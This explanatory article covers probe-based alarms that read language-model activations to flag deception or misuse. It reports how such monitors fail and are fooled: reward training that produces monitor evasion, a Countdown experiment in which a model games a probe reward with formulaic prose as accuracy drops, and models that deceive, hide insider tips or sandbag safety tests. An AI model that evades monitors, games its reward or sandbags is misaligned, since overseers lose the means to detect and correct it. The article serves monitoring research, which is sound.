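# Acting on correlational alarms from inside AI models

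## What is an alarm on a model's internals?

An internal alarm is a monitor that reads the numbers a language model computes while it processes text, turns them into a score, and fires when the score passes a threshold. Developers build such alarms to catch misuse, deception and made-up facts, and some now run on live products. Google uses these alarms to look for cyberattack requests sent to its Gemini models, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which such an alarm screens every exchange with the company's model, Claude, and passes suspicious ones to a stronger check.

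These alarms rest on correlation. A developer finds a pattern in the model's internal numbers that has accompanied a failure, and the alarm fires when the pattern recurs. Usually nobody knows what causes the pattern. The operator still blocks the reply, has someone review it, or adjusts the model until the pattern disappears. Whether any of these responses is wise depends partly on how the alarm works.

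### What the alarm reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers (Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80). Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms each token's numbers separately. The numbers computed along the way are called the model's activations.

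Most alarms read the activations at one place, the residual stream. The name comes from the way layers work: they add to a token's list and do not overwrite it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out some rescaling, layer ℓ computes

h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream after any layer is the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything the modules so far have added. In a large model, it holds thousands of numbers per token, and people need some method of translating them because they can't learn anything by looking at the numbers directly.

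### How to build a probe

The most common translator is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from activations. Suppose a retailer wants to know when its customer-service assistant deceives customers.

The retailer's engineers first collect replies and label each one deceptive (1) or honest (0). Carelessly chosen examples train the probe to detect the wrong thing. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect conversations in which a model's words could lead to serious harm. They had another model write the examples, then removed the ambiguous ones and those that a simple word counter could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial". Kramár and colleagues added harmless cybersecurity questions that look like attack requests, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting the topic.

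Next, the engineers run every example through the assistant, without changing it, and save the activations from one layer. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 after testing other layers on held-out data.

Then comes the fitting. The probe has a weight vector w, with one weight for each number in the activation, and an offset b. Its score for an activation x is

score = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

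The product w·x multiplies each number in x by its weight and adds up the results, and the sigmoid maps w·x + b to a score between 0 and 1. Fitting means adjusting w and b until the deceptive examples score near 1 and the honest ones near 0. For example, with only two numbers, let x = (2, −1), w = (0.8, −0.5) and b = −1.1. Then w·x + b = 1.6 + 0.5 − 1.1 = 1, and the score is about 0.73.

Geometrically, the vector w is an arrow, called the probe direction, in the space of possible activations. The score rises as an activation moves along it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes w·x + b as the signed distance from the probe's boundary, scaled by the length of w.

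A reply has many tokens, though, and the operator needs one score for the whole reply. Averaging the token scores can fail badly on long texts, because a few harmful tokens barely change the average. In the Gemini tests, a linear probe with plain averaging missed 99% of the attack requests buried in very long prompts. A linear probe that took the peak of a moving average missed under 2%, but it flagged about 14% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for plain averaging. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's system, smooths the score over a sliding window of tokens during training, so that one stray token cannot cause an entire exchange to be flagged.

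The last part of an alarm is its threshold. Kramár and colleagues set theirs by minimising a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. An operator who had different traffic and weighed these errors differently would set a different threshold.

Alarms can also use several methods related to linear probes. A nonlinear probe replaces the single weighted sum with a small neural network, so it can separate cases that a flat boundary cannot. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few "features" drawn from a large dictionary, and an alarm can monitor one of those features. A difference-of-means vector is the average activation over failures minus the average over harmless cases. An alarm can use this vector as a direction without any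 fitting.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Imagine that the retailer's assistant writes 10,000 replies, of which 100 are deceptive. Give the alarm the error rates that McKenzie and colleagues measured for their best probe at a strict threshold. The counts come out like this:

| | Alarm fires | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies | 43 | 57 | 100 |
| Honest replies | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

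The true positive rate is the share of real failures that the alarm flags, here 43 of 100, or 43%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, here 43 of 142, or about 30%. So about seven in ten flagged replies are honest, even though the alarm flags only one in a hundred honest replies. Precision falls further as deception gets rarer, while the other two rates can stay the same.

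Papers often report an alarm's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Because AUROC covers all thresholds, an alarm can score well on it and still perform poorly at the strict threshold it will have to use. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, with false positives held to 1%, their best probe caught the 43% shown in the table, and the best language-model monitor they tried caught 55%.

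### Why operators want them

The main advantage of a probe is that it needs little extra computing. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) points out that a probe reuses activations the model computes anyway, while the usual alternative is a second language model that reads every exchange. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about a million times less computing than language-model monitors of similar accuracy. Anthropic's first classifiers, which read only text, added 23.7% to the computing required, while its newer system, which starts with a probe, adds about 1%.

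The other attraction is that activations may contain information missing from the output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer from a model's activations when its text gave a hallucinated one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release using a tool that turns activations into sentences. They found cases where the activations represented the situation as a test but the model's text never mentioned this. *SynthDeception* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that probes can outperform strong monitors restricted to an agent's visible actions.

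This hope goes well beyond the evidence. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that activation-based lie detectors did much worse on models that researchers had trained to hold hidden beliefs, which is close to the case an operator would most want to catch.

### Readable information and used information

If the retailer's probe does well on every test, the retailer has learned that the label "deceptive" can be predicted from the activations. The assistant still may not use the probe direction when it writes a deceptive reply.

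The distinction between what information is present in a network and what the network does with it is as old as probing. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) used probes to test whether information about some factor was present at a given place in an image classifier. The probes measured the network without influencing it, and the paper compares them to thermometers placed at many points.

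A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Early users of probes often overlooked this distinction, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) made explicit. The probe is trained after the model, and its training doesn't take into account what the model does next with its activations. *Probing Classifiers* reviews experiments that changed models' activations to test whether the models use the information probes find, and the results are mixed. In one, researchers shifted a language model's activations in the direction indicated by a grammar probe, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects, so it was apparently using that information. In another, researchers erased grammatical properties that probes could easily read, and the model's ability to predict words did not necessarily suffer much.

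Barez and colleagues describe two ways a probe can be accurate about something the model doesn't use. The probe may rely on a feature that merely correlates with the label, or it may detect information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

In a small experiment on Google's Gemma-2-9B model, a probe of roughly the retailer's kind picked up some features that drove the model's answers and many that did not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and tested an existing probe for truth. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they lined up with the probe direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing shared features flipped between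 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features found only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Over five reruns, the gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower, at 10.5% against 5.9%. The experiment covered one model and a task with one-word answers, so the percentages may not hold for other models or tasks.

For some purposes, it is enough that a signal can be read from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. The detector uses a direction in activation space, computed from the difference in activations between a yes and a no to a question about doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. Someone who only wants to filter out triggered inputs may not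 need to know why it works.

### Four things to do with a flag

In the retailer example, a customer asks about a refund, and the assistant writes that it went through on Tuesday. The deception probe scores the reply 0.94, above the threshold of 0.9. The operator now knows that the activations behind this reply resemble those behind replies labelled deceptive, but not why. The refund may never have gone through, and the assistant's activations may encode that fact. The assistant may have guessed. Or the reply may be true but have a soothing tone that the deceptive training examples happened to share.

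Operators usually choose among four symptom-targeted responses, which act on the flagged case or signal rather than its cause. A causal follow-up is an investigation that changes inputs, activations or training to find out why the alarm fired, and it takes much more work.

The quickest response is to stop the reply. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software with two modes, one of which can do this. An inline probe runs as part of generation and can stop it before the next token, though servers that handle many requests at once should be expected to produce at least one extra token. An asynchronous probe runs alongside generation without delaying it and only observes. Stopping a false reply protects this customer, but the operator won't know whether the reply was false unless someone checks. Stopping it also leaves the model unchanged for the next customer.

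The operator can instead send the reply to a reviewer, either a person or a larger model. In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a reviewer. In the Gemini tests, a probe that deferred to a full language model on 8% of prompts made fewer errors than either alone, although the error bars were wide. A reviewer with access to the refund records can check whether the money moved on Tuesday. It is harder to tell from the text what the assistant's activations encoded about the refund, so even if the reviewer clears the reply, the operator may not learn why the alarm fired.

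A more invasive option is to change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a chosen direction, and ablation removes one. To ablate the probe direction w from an activation h, the operator computes

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The product w·h̃ is now exactly zero, so at that layer the probe's score is sigmoid(b) for every reply, true or false. The alarm is silent by construction, so its silence is not evidence of honesty. Later layers may not have used that direction, in which case the customer gets the same wrong date and the operator has lost the alarm. But Barez and colleagues caution that an unchanged reply would not prove the direction irrelevant, since the model may carry the same information along another route.

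Finally, the developer can train on the score, either by penalising replies that set off the alarm or by using the alarm to decide which replies to reward. This changes the model's weights and so affects every later conversation. The score may then fall because the assistant has stopped announcing refunds it has not checked, or because it still announces them but with activations or wording that the probe no longer flags, which is called monitor evasion. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) covers both outcomes. Its detector depended heavily on whether a statement was true but also somewhat on spurious cues, and the researchers could write an example by hand that misled it. To tell the two outcomes apart, the retailer needs a held-out measure, which is a test of the failure that plays no part in training. For example, the retailer could compare what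 the assistant tells customers with the refund ledger.

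## When is a correlation enough to act on?

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) separates decisions that depend on a prediction from decisions that depend on a cause. Someone who sees dark clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work needs only a decent forecast, but someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Operators of internal alarms make both kinds of decision, often with the same probe.

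The distinction fits in one equation. Let Y be the outcome (rain), X₀ the action, and π(X₀, Y) the payoff. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)·(∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the action's direct payoff. For an umbrella, that depends on whether it rains, so the decision-maker has to predict rain, Y. The rest of the payoff comes from the action's effect on Y, which is zero for an umbrella because umbrellas don't change the weather. A rain dance has no direct payoff, so its value depends entirely on ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of dancing on rain, which even a perfect forecast doesn't estimate.

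The paper's real example is joint surgery. A new hip or knee takes months to benefit the patient, so the operation is futile for someone who soon dies. Kleinberg and colleagues used the US Medicare records of 98,090 hip and knee replacement patients to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They estimated that giving the riskiest tenth of these operations to eligible patients at median risk instead would avert 10,512 futile operations a year. The variables in the model didn't have to be causes of death. But the team left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself could have caused some of them, and the problem would then no longer have been one of pure prediction.

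A correlation can be enough to act on if the retailer only wants to block the assistant's message about Tuesday's refund or send it to a reviewer. Neither action changes whether the message is false, so the alarm only has to predict well. Steering and training are meant to make the assistant produce fewer false messages, so the retailer needs to know how changing the signal that triggers the alarm would affect them.

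### Seeing a signal and setting it

In statistical notation, P(failure | signal) is the share of failures among cases where the signal appears on its own. It can differ greatly from P(failure | do(signal)), the share of failures after someone sets the signal from outside and lets everything else follow.

Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 replies about refunds, and in 100 of them its lookup in the refund ledger fails. It then guesses, and 60 of the 100 guesses are false. It also tends to adopt a soothing tone when this happens, and a "soothing tone" feature is active in 80 of those 100 replies, at the same rate in the true and false ones. When the lookup works, every reply is true, but the feature is still active in 90 of the 900.

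The feature is active in 170 replies, of which 48 are false (28%), and inactive in 830, of which 12 are false (1.4%). The tone has no influence on whether a reply is true, so after the feature is ablated, the assistant gives customers the same 60 wrong answers in a flatter tone, and P(false | do(feature off)) is still 6%. An operator who read the correlation as causal would wrongly expect ablation to cut the rate of false replies from 6% to 1.4%.

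A shared cause, the failed lookup, produced that correlation. There are at least two other possibilities. The feature might cause the failure, for instance if it encodes an aim to reassure the customer whatever the ledger shows, and later layers act on it. Or the feature might only track a topic. If the engineers took most of their deceptive examples from refund chats and most of their honest ones from chats about opening hours, they may have built a refund detector. The four responses fare differently in each case:

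| Link between feature and failure | Block or review | Steer or ablate | Train on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature causes the failure | Works if precision is high enough | Can work, unless the model has another route to the same reply | Can work, with the same risk |
| Both have a shared cause | Works if precision is high enough | Silences the alarm and leaves the failures | May remove the feature, the failures or both |
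| The feature tracks the topic | Works only while the topic and the failure go together | Leaves the failures and may damage honest replies on the topic | May teach the model to avoid or disguise the topic |

All three could give the same AUROC on the developer's test set if the test examples came from the same collection as the training examples. So a good test score supports blocking, at least on similar traffic, but doesn't show whether steering or training would help.

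### The price of a false alarm

Even for blocking, "predicts well" needs a number. Let p be the probability that a flagged exchange is a real failure, C_miss the cost of letting a failure through, and C_false the cost of blocking a harmless exchange. Letting the exchange through costs p·C_miss on average, and blocking it costs (1−p)·C_false. The operator should block when

p·C_miss > (1−p)·C_false

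or, rearranged, when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss). If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, blocking pays as soon as p passes 10%.

It can thus be right to block an exchange that is probably harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, illustrates this with card fraud. Suppose a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase, loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, loses the whole amount by approving a fraudulent one, and earns 2% by approving a legitimate one. The bank should then refuse a $1,000 purchase if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, but a $10 purchase only if it is above about 40%. A retailer could likewise set a lower blocking threshold for messages about large refunds than for messages about small ones.

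The harder quantity is p, because it depends on how common failures are. Take a million exchanges with 100 failures among them, and an alarm with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%:

- hits: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- precision: 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9%

Blocking every flagged exchange is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than 9,999 / 90, or about 111, times as much as a false alarm. If a wrongly blocked reply costs the retailer ten cents in staff time, a deceptive one has to cost it more than $11. A false refund promise may well cost that much, and help with a serious crime surely would, but it is much less obvious that a slightly exaggerated product description would.

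Raising the true positive rate hardly helps, because an alarm that caught all 100 failures would still have a precision of only 1%. For at least half of its flags to be correct at the original 90% true positive rate, the alarm could flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless exchanges. A milder response also lowers the required ratio. If sending an exchange to a reviewer is a tenth as bad as wrongly blocking it, and the reviewer makes no mistakes, the ratio drops from 111 to about 11.

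Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same arithmetic to computer security. The paper's example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. From studies of plant control rooms, Axelsson expected staff to stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false, although nobody had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection.

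The probe's own score is a poor substitute for p. Developers often train on roughly equal numbers of failures and harmless cases, whereas live traffic contains far fewer failures. Elkan gives a formula for the correction, on the assumption that only the base rate has changed. For a probe that developers trained on a half-and-half mixture, and whose scores are accurate probabilities on that mixture, it comes to

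p = b·s / (b·s + (1−b)(1−s))

where s is the score and b is the share of failures in live traffic. The refund message from earlier scored 0.94. If 1% of the assistant's replies are deceptive, that score corresponds to a probability of about 14%. At one in 10,000 it corresponds to less than 0.2%.

C_miss also includes a causal assumption, because it should count only the harm that blocking prevents. If a blocked user rewords the request and gets the answer on the second try, the block prevented very little, however accurate the alarm was.

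### How acting on a signal can break it

The rule also assumes that the alarm will keep getting the kind of traffic it was tested on. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, warned that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. The version people usually quote, that when a measure becomes a target it stops being a good measure, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

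Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four mechanisms, which carry over to alarms fairly directly. In the *regressional* kind, choosing cases by an imperfect score also selects for the score's errors. A developer who keeps only the lowest-scoring replies keeps some honest ones and some dishonest ones that the probe scored too low. In the *extremal* kind, selection reaches cases unlike any in the original data, where the old relationship no longer holds. The *causal* kind requires an intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning and makes the grades a bad measure of it. Ablating a probe direction likewise makes the probe a bad measure. The *adversarial* kind involves someone with different goals, such as a user who has worked out what gets blocked.

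*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a causal case relevant to language models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model (a network trained to score answers) may learn to reward length. Selecting for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. Long tails favour the harmful form. An AUROC reveals little about this tail because it mostly reflects typical cases. A few strange replies that the probe gets badly wrong barely change the AUROC, but training that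 optimizes for low scores may well produce exactly those replies.

Goodhart's law covers pressure on a measure. A prediction can also change what it predicts simply because people act on it. In the main example of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, a bank predicts that an applicant may default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. For an alarm, θ would be the probe's weights and threshold, and D(θ) the traffic after users have got used to it. The usual remedy is to retrain on the new data:

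θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises average loss on D(θ(t))

Each round of retraining fits the model to traffic that the previous round produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the traffic is only mildly sensitive to changes in the model. Without those conditions, it may never converge.

They illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Retraining turns the prediction strength θ into μ + εθ, where μ is the real effect and ε is the strength of the feedback. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, θ goes from 0.2 to 0.25 to 0.2625 and levels off near 0.267. Oddly, the lowest error comes at θ = 0.4, because a bolder prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in an overview also called *Performative Prediction*, describe these as two separate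 ways for a predictor to do well, learning and steering. ("Steering" here means influencing people, not adding vectors to activations.)

Security alarms probably have the opposite kind of feedback, in which acting on a prediction makes it less accurate. An attacker who gets blocked tries another wording, so the old pattern becomes rarer among attacks. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts adversarial attacks as a case of performative prediction for this reason. Traffic also changes for reasons unrelated to the alarm, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models both sources of change together. If the precision of the retailer's alarm drops in December, fraudsters may have adapted, or more people may be asking about gifts. Retraining can help in either case, but only fraudsters will change their behavior in response.

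Not every adaptation is bad. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a software company that filters job applicants by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants find out and contribute more. If contributing builds skill, the company gets better engineers. If contributions were only a by-product of skill, it gets busier applicants who are no more able. Miller and colleagues call the first result *improvement* and the second *gaming*, and they measure the difference as

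I(f) = E[Y after people adapt to rule f] − E[Y before]

where Y is the quality that the company cares about, in this case skill. They prove that designing a rule that reliably produces improvement is as hard as working out which variables cause which.

Rewarding a signal can work even when the signal isn't a cause, as an example from Miller and colleagues shows. An exam has roughly the same structure. Exam marks don't cause knowledge, but students study when that is the easiest way to raise their marks. Whether rewarding a non-causal signal works depends on which response is easiest for those being rewarded. A training process isn't a strategic applicant, but it also tends to favor the changes that most easily raise the reward. Training on the deception score is therefore more likely to end in monitor evasion if the assistant can lower the score more easily by rewording than by checking the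 ledger.

### Suppressing a warning sign

The classic case of making matters worse by removing a warning sign comes from cardiology. After a heart attack, some patients have extra beats that start too early in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that people with such arrhythmias have almost four times the risk of death from cardiac complications. Three new drugs suppressed the early beats, and more than 200,000 people a year in the United States came to take them although no trial had shown that they saved lives.

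The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing early heartbeats, a warning sign, would prevent deaths. Doctors first gave each patient one of the drugs. By March 1989, the drugs had suppressed early beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and doctors randomly assigned only these patients to the drug or a placebo. Treatment had therefore already removed the warning sign in every patient compared. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) recorded 56 deaths among 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, and 22 among 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, summarised in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) had died after an average of ten months.

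The likely reason is that flecainide slows electrical signals in the heart. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, explain that in tissue still short of blood, this slowing can let a signal loop back and set off a new, dangerous rhythm. The drug suppressed the early beats but probably caused this more dangerous rhythm in some patients.

Fleming and DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make," and they list several ways a treatment can improve a sign without helping the patient. The sign may not be on the causal path to the harm, or the treatment may affect only one of several paths. They stress most that the treatment may have other effects that nobody was looking for. Steering a model carries this last risk too, because later layers may use the altered numbers for other purposes.

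An analysis of 50 trials found that treatments that lowered cholesterol cut deaths from coronary heart disease by 9% but raised deaths from other causes by 24%, leaving total deaths about 1% higher. In a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. These trials all used cholesterol as the sign but tested different treatments. If the same holds for language models, a developer who shows that one way of lowering a probe's score reduces deception has learned little about whether other ways of lowering it would do the same.

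The arrhythmia trial did not show that suppressing early beats is always a mistake. Most of its patients had suffered a heart attack within the previous 30 days, and many had weakened hearts. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors applied the result to patients the trial didn't cover, although they admit that the evidence for using flecainide more widely is still mostly observational. Flecainide remains a standard treatment for some other rhythm disorders.

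### One probe in several roles

A small experiment on a language model comes close to comparing an action that needs only a good prediction, like carrying an umbrella, with one that needs a causal effect, like a rain dance. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used one kind of probe to choose answers, steer the model and reward it. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its task, Countdown, was to combine three or four small numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. A simple program can check every answer, so the students always knew when the probe was wrong.

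The model was first trained with the checker's verdict as the reward. A linear probe was then fitted to the activations at the token that closes the model's reasoning, just before it answers. The probe predicts whether that answer will be right, so a high score here is a good sign. On 406 held-out problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.98.

The probe was very useful for choosing among finished answers. The model's first attempt was right 54.9% of the time. When the students sampled 16 attempts per problem and kept the one the probe scored highest, accuracy rose to 67.0%. When they let the model answer only the half of the problems where the probe's confidence was highest, it got 98% of them right.

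Steering with the probe direction had no detectable effect. Adding it to the activations at three strengths changed accuracy by −7, +2 and −3 points compared with adding a random direction. With only 97 test cases, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but one might expect a larger effect if the model were relying on a direction that predicts success this well.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then made the probe's score the reward. In one run, which began from the model already trained on the checker, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 training steps while the checker's average mark fell from 0.57 to 0.32. This 25-point loss is their headline result, but the loss on held-out problems was larger, at 31 points. For about the first 30 steps, score and accuracy stayed close together, so nothing looked wrong. The other run began from an earlier version of the model, and its held-out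 accuracy fell 22 points, from 29.0% to 7.3%.

The model had learned to imitate the style of correct answers. In its ordinary output, correct answers tended to come with tidy, methodical prose, and the probe had evidently picked up the prose along with the correctness. The students counted stock elements such as "step by step", "therefore" and "this works". Before the second run, 15% of outputs contained at least three kinds of these elements; afterwards, all outputs did. The correlation between the count and correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03. Given 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, the retrained model offered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. This is gaming in Miller and colleagues' sense, because the style was easier to produce than the arithmetic.

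Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that the reward turned the probe direction into a partial cause of correct answers, but the evidence is weak. When they repeated the steering test on the model from the first run, accuracy at one of the three strengths was 8 points higher with the probe direction than with a random one. Most of that gap came from the random direction making the model worse, and the probe direction raised accuracy by less than 2 points over no steering. At the highest strength, the probe direction did worse than the random one.

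Two compromises avoided the collapse. In one, the students multiplied the probe's score by the checker's, so that a wrong answer could earn at most a tenth of the full reward. In the other, they used the probe to choose which four of eight attempts the model would learn from, and still used the checker to set the reward. In both cases, accuracy was slightly higher than with the checker alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both designs depend on a reliable checker, and an operator who resorts to an internal alarm usually doesn't have one.

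The steering and reward results come from a single small model, one arithmetic task and one training algorithm, with one reward run from each starting point. On a model three times the size, the students repeated only the prediction and selection tests, where the probe gained 8.6 points. A probe for lying might also pick up very different cues from a probe for arithmetic mistakes. In the earlier work on lie detectors, preference training produced honesty under some conditions and evasion under others, so the collapse isn't inevitable.

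## What do these alarms respond to?

The probe in the Countdown experiment had an AUROC of 0.98, but it partly detected tidy prose. An alarm may fire because the failure is happening, because the model is in a situation where the failure is common, or because the text contains wording that accompanied the failure in the training examples. The retailer's alarm, for example, could be responding to a false statement about a refund, to any conversation about refunds, or to a soothing tone. Researchers have built several tests to distinguish these causes.

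### An early success

Much of the later work on deception alarms builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, in which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B. For one, they used true scientific statements preceded by an instruction to be honest or dishonest, so that only the instruction differed between the two classes. For the other, they used short role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

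They then tested the probes on more realistic deception. The model played a trading agent that concealed its use of an insider tip, a dishonest car salesman, and a test-taker that deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat replies triggered the alarm, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged the probe too weak to be a robust defence. It sometimes fired because the text was about deception, and it fired on some honest replies for no reason they could identify. The 1% false positive rate was measured on chat unrelated to deception. Honest replies about fraud are harder to classify correctly, and a retailer's assistant writes many of them.

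Cooney and colleagues later found a problem with the threshold. Because a reply's score is the average over its tokens, the threshold should be the level that 1% of harmless replies exceed. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and used the level that 1% of tokens exceeded. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work with a threshold set by reply, the share of deceptive replies caught on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

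In *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence in this field, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of probe on only honest examples to show that surface features can cause false alarms. They list high-stakes vocabulary, villainous characters, role-play and negative sentiment as likely triggers.

### Single words

Sometimes a single word can trigger an alarm. McKenzie and colleagues built a probe to detect high-stakes conversations. It flagged a message in which a user described going through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery and asked whether this was very wrong. When they deleted the word "emergency", the probe no longer flagged the message.

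The same probe could also miss real danger. Its score was lowered by jokes, by ethical-sounding language, as in a prompt in favour of "responsible money laundering", and by padding, such as a request for a Barcelona itinerary placed before a request for instructions on harassing people.

In one case, an attention probe classified a prompt about a jammer as harmless because it gave most of the weight to "research" and "purposes" rather than to "jammer", the word that indicated high stakes.

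McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 such prompts by hand to fool the probe, so we know it makes these errors but not how often it makes them in ordinary traffic. The word-counter filter they had applied to the training data evidently wasn't enough to prevent them.

### Recognising the dataset

Wording can also reveal which dataset an example came from. Developers of detectors for prompt attacks (inputs meant to hijack a model or get around its safety training) usually pool many public datasets. Some contain only attacks and others only harmless text, such as emails from the energy company Enron. A probe that learns to recognise Enron emails can correctly label them all as harmless without learning anything about attacks. A random split into training and test examples won't expose this, because both sets contain Enron emails.

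Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, instead trained a linear probe on all but one of a benchmark's 18 datasets (105,000 examples in total), tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. Datasets with a single label don't fully explain the gap, because it was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed attacks with harmless text.

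To find the shortcuts, Fomin trained a probe on sparse autoencoder features and computed how well each feature's weight survived the loss of a dataset:

r_j = the minimum over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

Here w_j is the weight of feature j in the full probe, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. A value near 1 means the feature is useful whichever datasets are present, while a value near or below zero means its usefulness depended on one of them. By this measure, 28–44% of the most heavily used features were shortcuts. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time.

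Standard remedies, such as reweighting examples or removing the directions that identify datasets, didn't close the gap. One likely reason is that those directions partly overlap with the ones that carry information about attacks. Adding examples from the setting where the alarm will run may help more. McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved their probe with just 32 such examples.

An alarm with an AUROC of 0.912 is still informative. At the same false positive rate on harmless text, Fomin's probes caught more attacks hidden in documents and tool results than the text-based detectors did. But an operator who expected 0.996 would set the threshold and staff the review queue for a much better alarm.

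### The situation or the act

Operators of AI agents want an alarm that fires before the agent does something harmful. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) tested three candidate alarms on three models and found none reliable.

The first alarm was a direction that perfectly separates a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original model (AUROC 1.000). The team then tested whether it crossed its threshold when it would need to, and it did so in none of the 143 contexts they audited just before the assistant's turn. They also gave the model the beginning of an unsafe response. The model continued it unsafely in 342 cases, and the alarm fired in none of them.

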